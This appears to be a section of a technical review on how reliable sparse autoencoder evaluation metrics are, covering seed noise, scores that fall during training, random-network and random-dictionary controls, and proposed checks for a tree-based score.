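An evaluation can give the same autoencoder different scores because it may sample different texts, start a probe from different weights or pick different features to describe. Chanin measured this noise by computing each SAEBench score five times, with different seeds, on a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features. He reports the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

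The noise was 0.2 per cent for the 113-task version of sparse probing with five features per probe, 0.5 per cent for automated interpretation, 4.4 per cent for SCR with ten features removed and 23 per cent for TPP with 50 features removed. Other public autoencoders, including ones for GPT-2 and a Llama model, showed the same general pattern.

Chanin uses the noise to calculate the smallest difference one can detect reliably from one evaluation of each autoencoder, about 3.9 times the standard deviation. This is 0.008 for the 113-task probing score. For TPP with 50 features removed it is 0.083, while the average score is 0.094, so one autoencoder could score almost twice as high as another by chance. Averaging several runs makes smaller differences detectable.

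RAVEL's main score has noise of only 0.2 per cent, but its two components each vary by more than 2 per cent. The main score is their average, so it can only be this steady if one component tends to fall when the other rises. Reporting only one component would give a much noisier result.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also calculated every score at 28 points as four large autoencoders trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL's main score improved. TPP fell for all four autoencoders when the test removed 50 or more features. SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders even at its usual setting of ten features, and for all four autoencoders at 50 or more.

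Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear warning sign about the metric, because it implies that training makes an autoencoder worse. This argument is not conclusive on its own, because features could become less separate while reconstruction improves. Absorption and composition can lower the training loss, and Ghosh and colleagues found less absorption in autoencoders trained on fewer tokens. The case against TPP and SCR is stronger because both scores also failed against the planted truth.

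### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Most research on autoencoders compares small variations of a design. Chanin imitated such a comparison with four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in how many nested reconstructions each training step used. He trained each version from three seeds and calculated 34 measures at nine points during training. For each measure, he asked how much of the variation came from the version, the seed and the point in training.

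The version accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the 34 measures. Pure noise would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand cases. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and one measures the share of features that are not dead. The other three are RAVEL's main score and the 113-task probing score with one and with five features per probe. The probing score with 2, 10 or 16 features did not reach the threshold. For SCR with ten features removed, the version explained only 9 per cent of the variation.

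This is discouraging for anyone choosing between similar autoencoders, since the one that scores best in a single training run may do so because of its seed. But the four versions might have almost equally separate features, in which case a good score should not distinguish them. The reconstruction measures show that the versions differ, but not that they differ in how separate their features are.

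The scores were also inconsistent with each other. The average rank correlation between scores was +0.44 for four very different autoencoders, but only +0.08 for four similar ones. Even the one-feature and ten-feature versions of the five-dataset probing score had a correlation of −0.4. Chanin concludes that researchers should avoid SCR and TPP, and he rates the 113-task probing score as the most reliable. That score uses far more tasks than the standard version and uses held-out data to set the penalty strength of its probes.

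### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the scores to networks without learned computation. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained top-k autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
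- the model at its random starting point, before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each block of weights kept its trained average and spread;
- the same randomised model, but with the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

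A language model described 100 features per autoencoder and then judged which highlighted tokens fitted each description. The scores for the randomised networks were often close to those for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction showed a broadly similar pattern. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores differ between trained and random single-layer networks. The gap was narrower in larger models.

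The simplest explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an input is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength, then multiplying it by a matrix of random weights gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder can find these new directions, and they may still correspond to particular words. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

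On this view, the features found in a random network are real, but they reflect the text and not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this with the *token entropy* of a feature, which measures how widely its activation is spread over tokens. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits.

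In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that features became less tied to single words. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. However, entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, and the control had the highest values because its features had no consistent relation to any token.

Heap and colleagues' result on average scores is good evidence that a high average for automated interpretation does not establish that features come from learning. Sampling more of the same features would not solve this problem. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

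### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained network but make part of the autoencoder random in their controls. One version fixes the encoder weights and another fixes the decoder directions. In a milder version, the decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

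| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the fully trained autoencoder on every measure. Autoencoders with fixed directions come closest on probing but do much worse on RAVEL, while those with directions near their random start show the opposite pattern. Across all experiments, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

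The mild control is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore align the directions considerably with real structure, and the encoder remains free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits similarity to a direction at right angles to 0.31, probing accuracy fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores are thus fairly, but not completely, insensitive to what the directions learn.

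For automated interpretation, the mild control scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Each score comes from one run with 200 features, so the difference may be due to chance.

Chanin used a harsher control, with entirely random weights and the same average number of active features as a public autoencoder. All six scores fell clearly. The score for probing with five features dropped from 0.86 to 0.74, automated interpretation from 0.79 to 0.69 and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29, while SCR and TPP fell to almost zero. An evaluator who saw only the probing score of 0.74 might mistake random features for weak but useful ones.

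Another of Chanin's controls kept all the trained weights but shuffled the decoder directions among the features. Scores for automated interpretation and both versions of probing did not change, because these methods use only the feature values. Scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP collapsed. SCR and TPP therefore detect damage that probing cannot, even though they rank intact autoencoders badly.

### Putting a tree test through the same checks

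The audits by Chanin, Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues did not include decision trees. Researchers have done some of this work for tree-based scores on short feature lists. Carbonneau and colleagues tested DCI on artificial representations with known flaws, and Locatello and colleagues measured how much supervised scores vary across repeated calculations. It is still unknown how a tree test on sparse autoencoder features would perform in all three checks.

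To check the scores against known truth, one could use the 35 synthetic autoencoders and, for each of many planted features, grow a tree that predicts whether the feature is active. The score should rise with MCC or F1, the oracle should need one split per label, and the trees should gain little on planted features that the autoencoder has not learned. One-feature sparse probing, whose correlation with MCC was +0.70, hints at the likely result, because a linear probe on a single feature is a threshold, like a split in a tree.

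Counting splits could also reveal absorption. Suppose a planted parent has four children, and the learned feature for the parent stays inactive whenever any child is active. A tree that predicts the parent then needs five splits, one on the parent's feature and one on each child's. It would need only one if the parent's feature were active exactly when the parent was. A tree deep enough for all five splits would be accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

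One could grow the trees several times on different samples, and on autoencoders trained from different seeds. Small changes in the data can completely change a tree's structure, so the number of splits may vary much more between runs than accuracy does. Chanin's results support averaging over many labels. Choosing each tree's depth by its accuracy on held-out data would be a mistake, because a deeper tree could compensate for mixed features. Using a fixed depth, or reporting the full curve of accuracy against depth, avoids this.

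The random-network check involves training an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the network, then using the same trees and labels. The choice of labels is critical because a random network preserves word identity well enough that a tree could probably detect commas with one split. A label that depends on context, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or a business, should give the trained network a clear advantage.

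A tree uses only feature values, so shuffling the decoder directions would leave its score unchanged, as it did for probing. Checking whether each feature also has the right direction would therefore require adding an editing test such as RAVEL.
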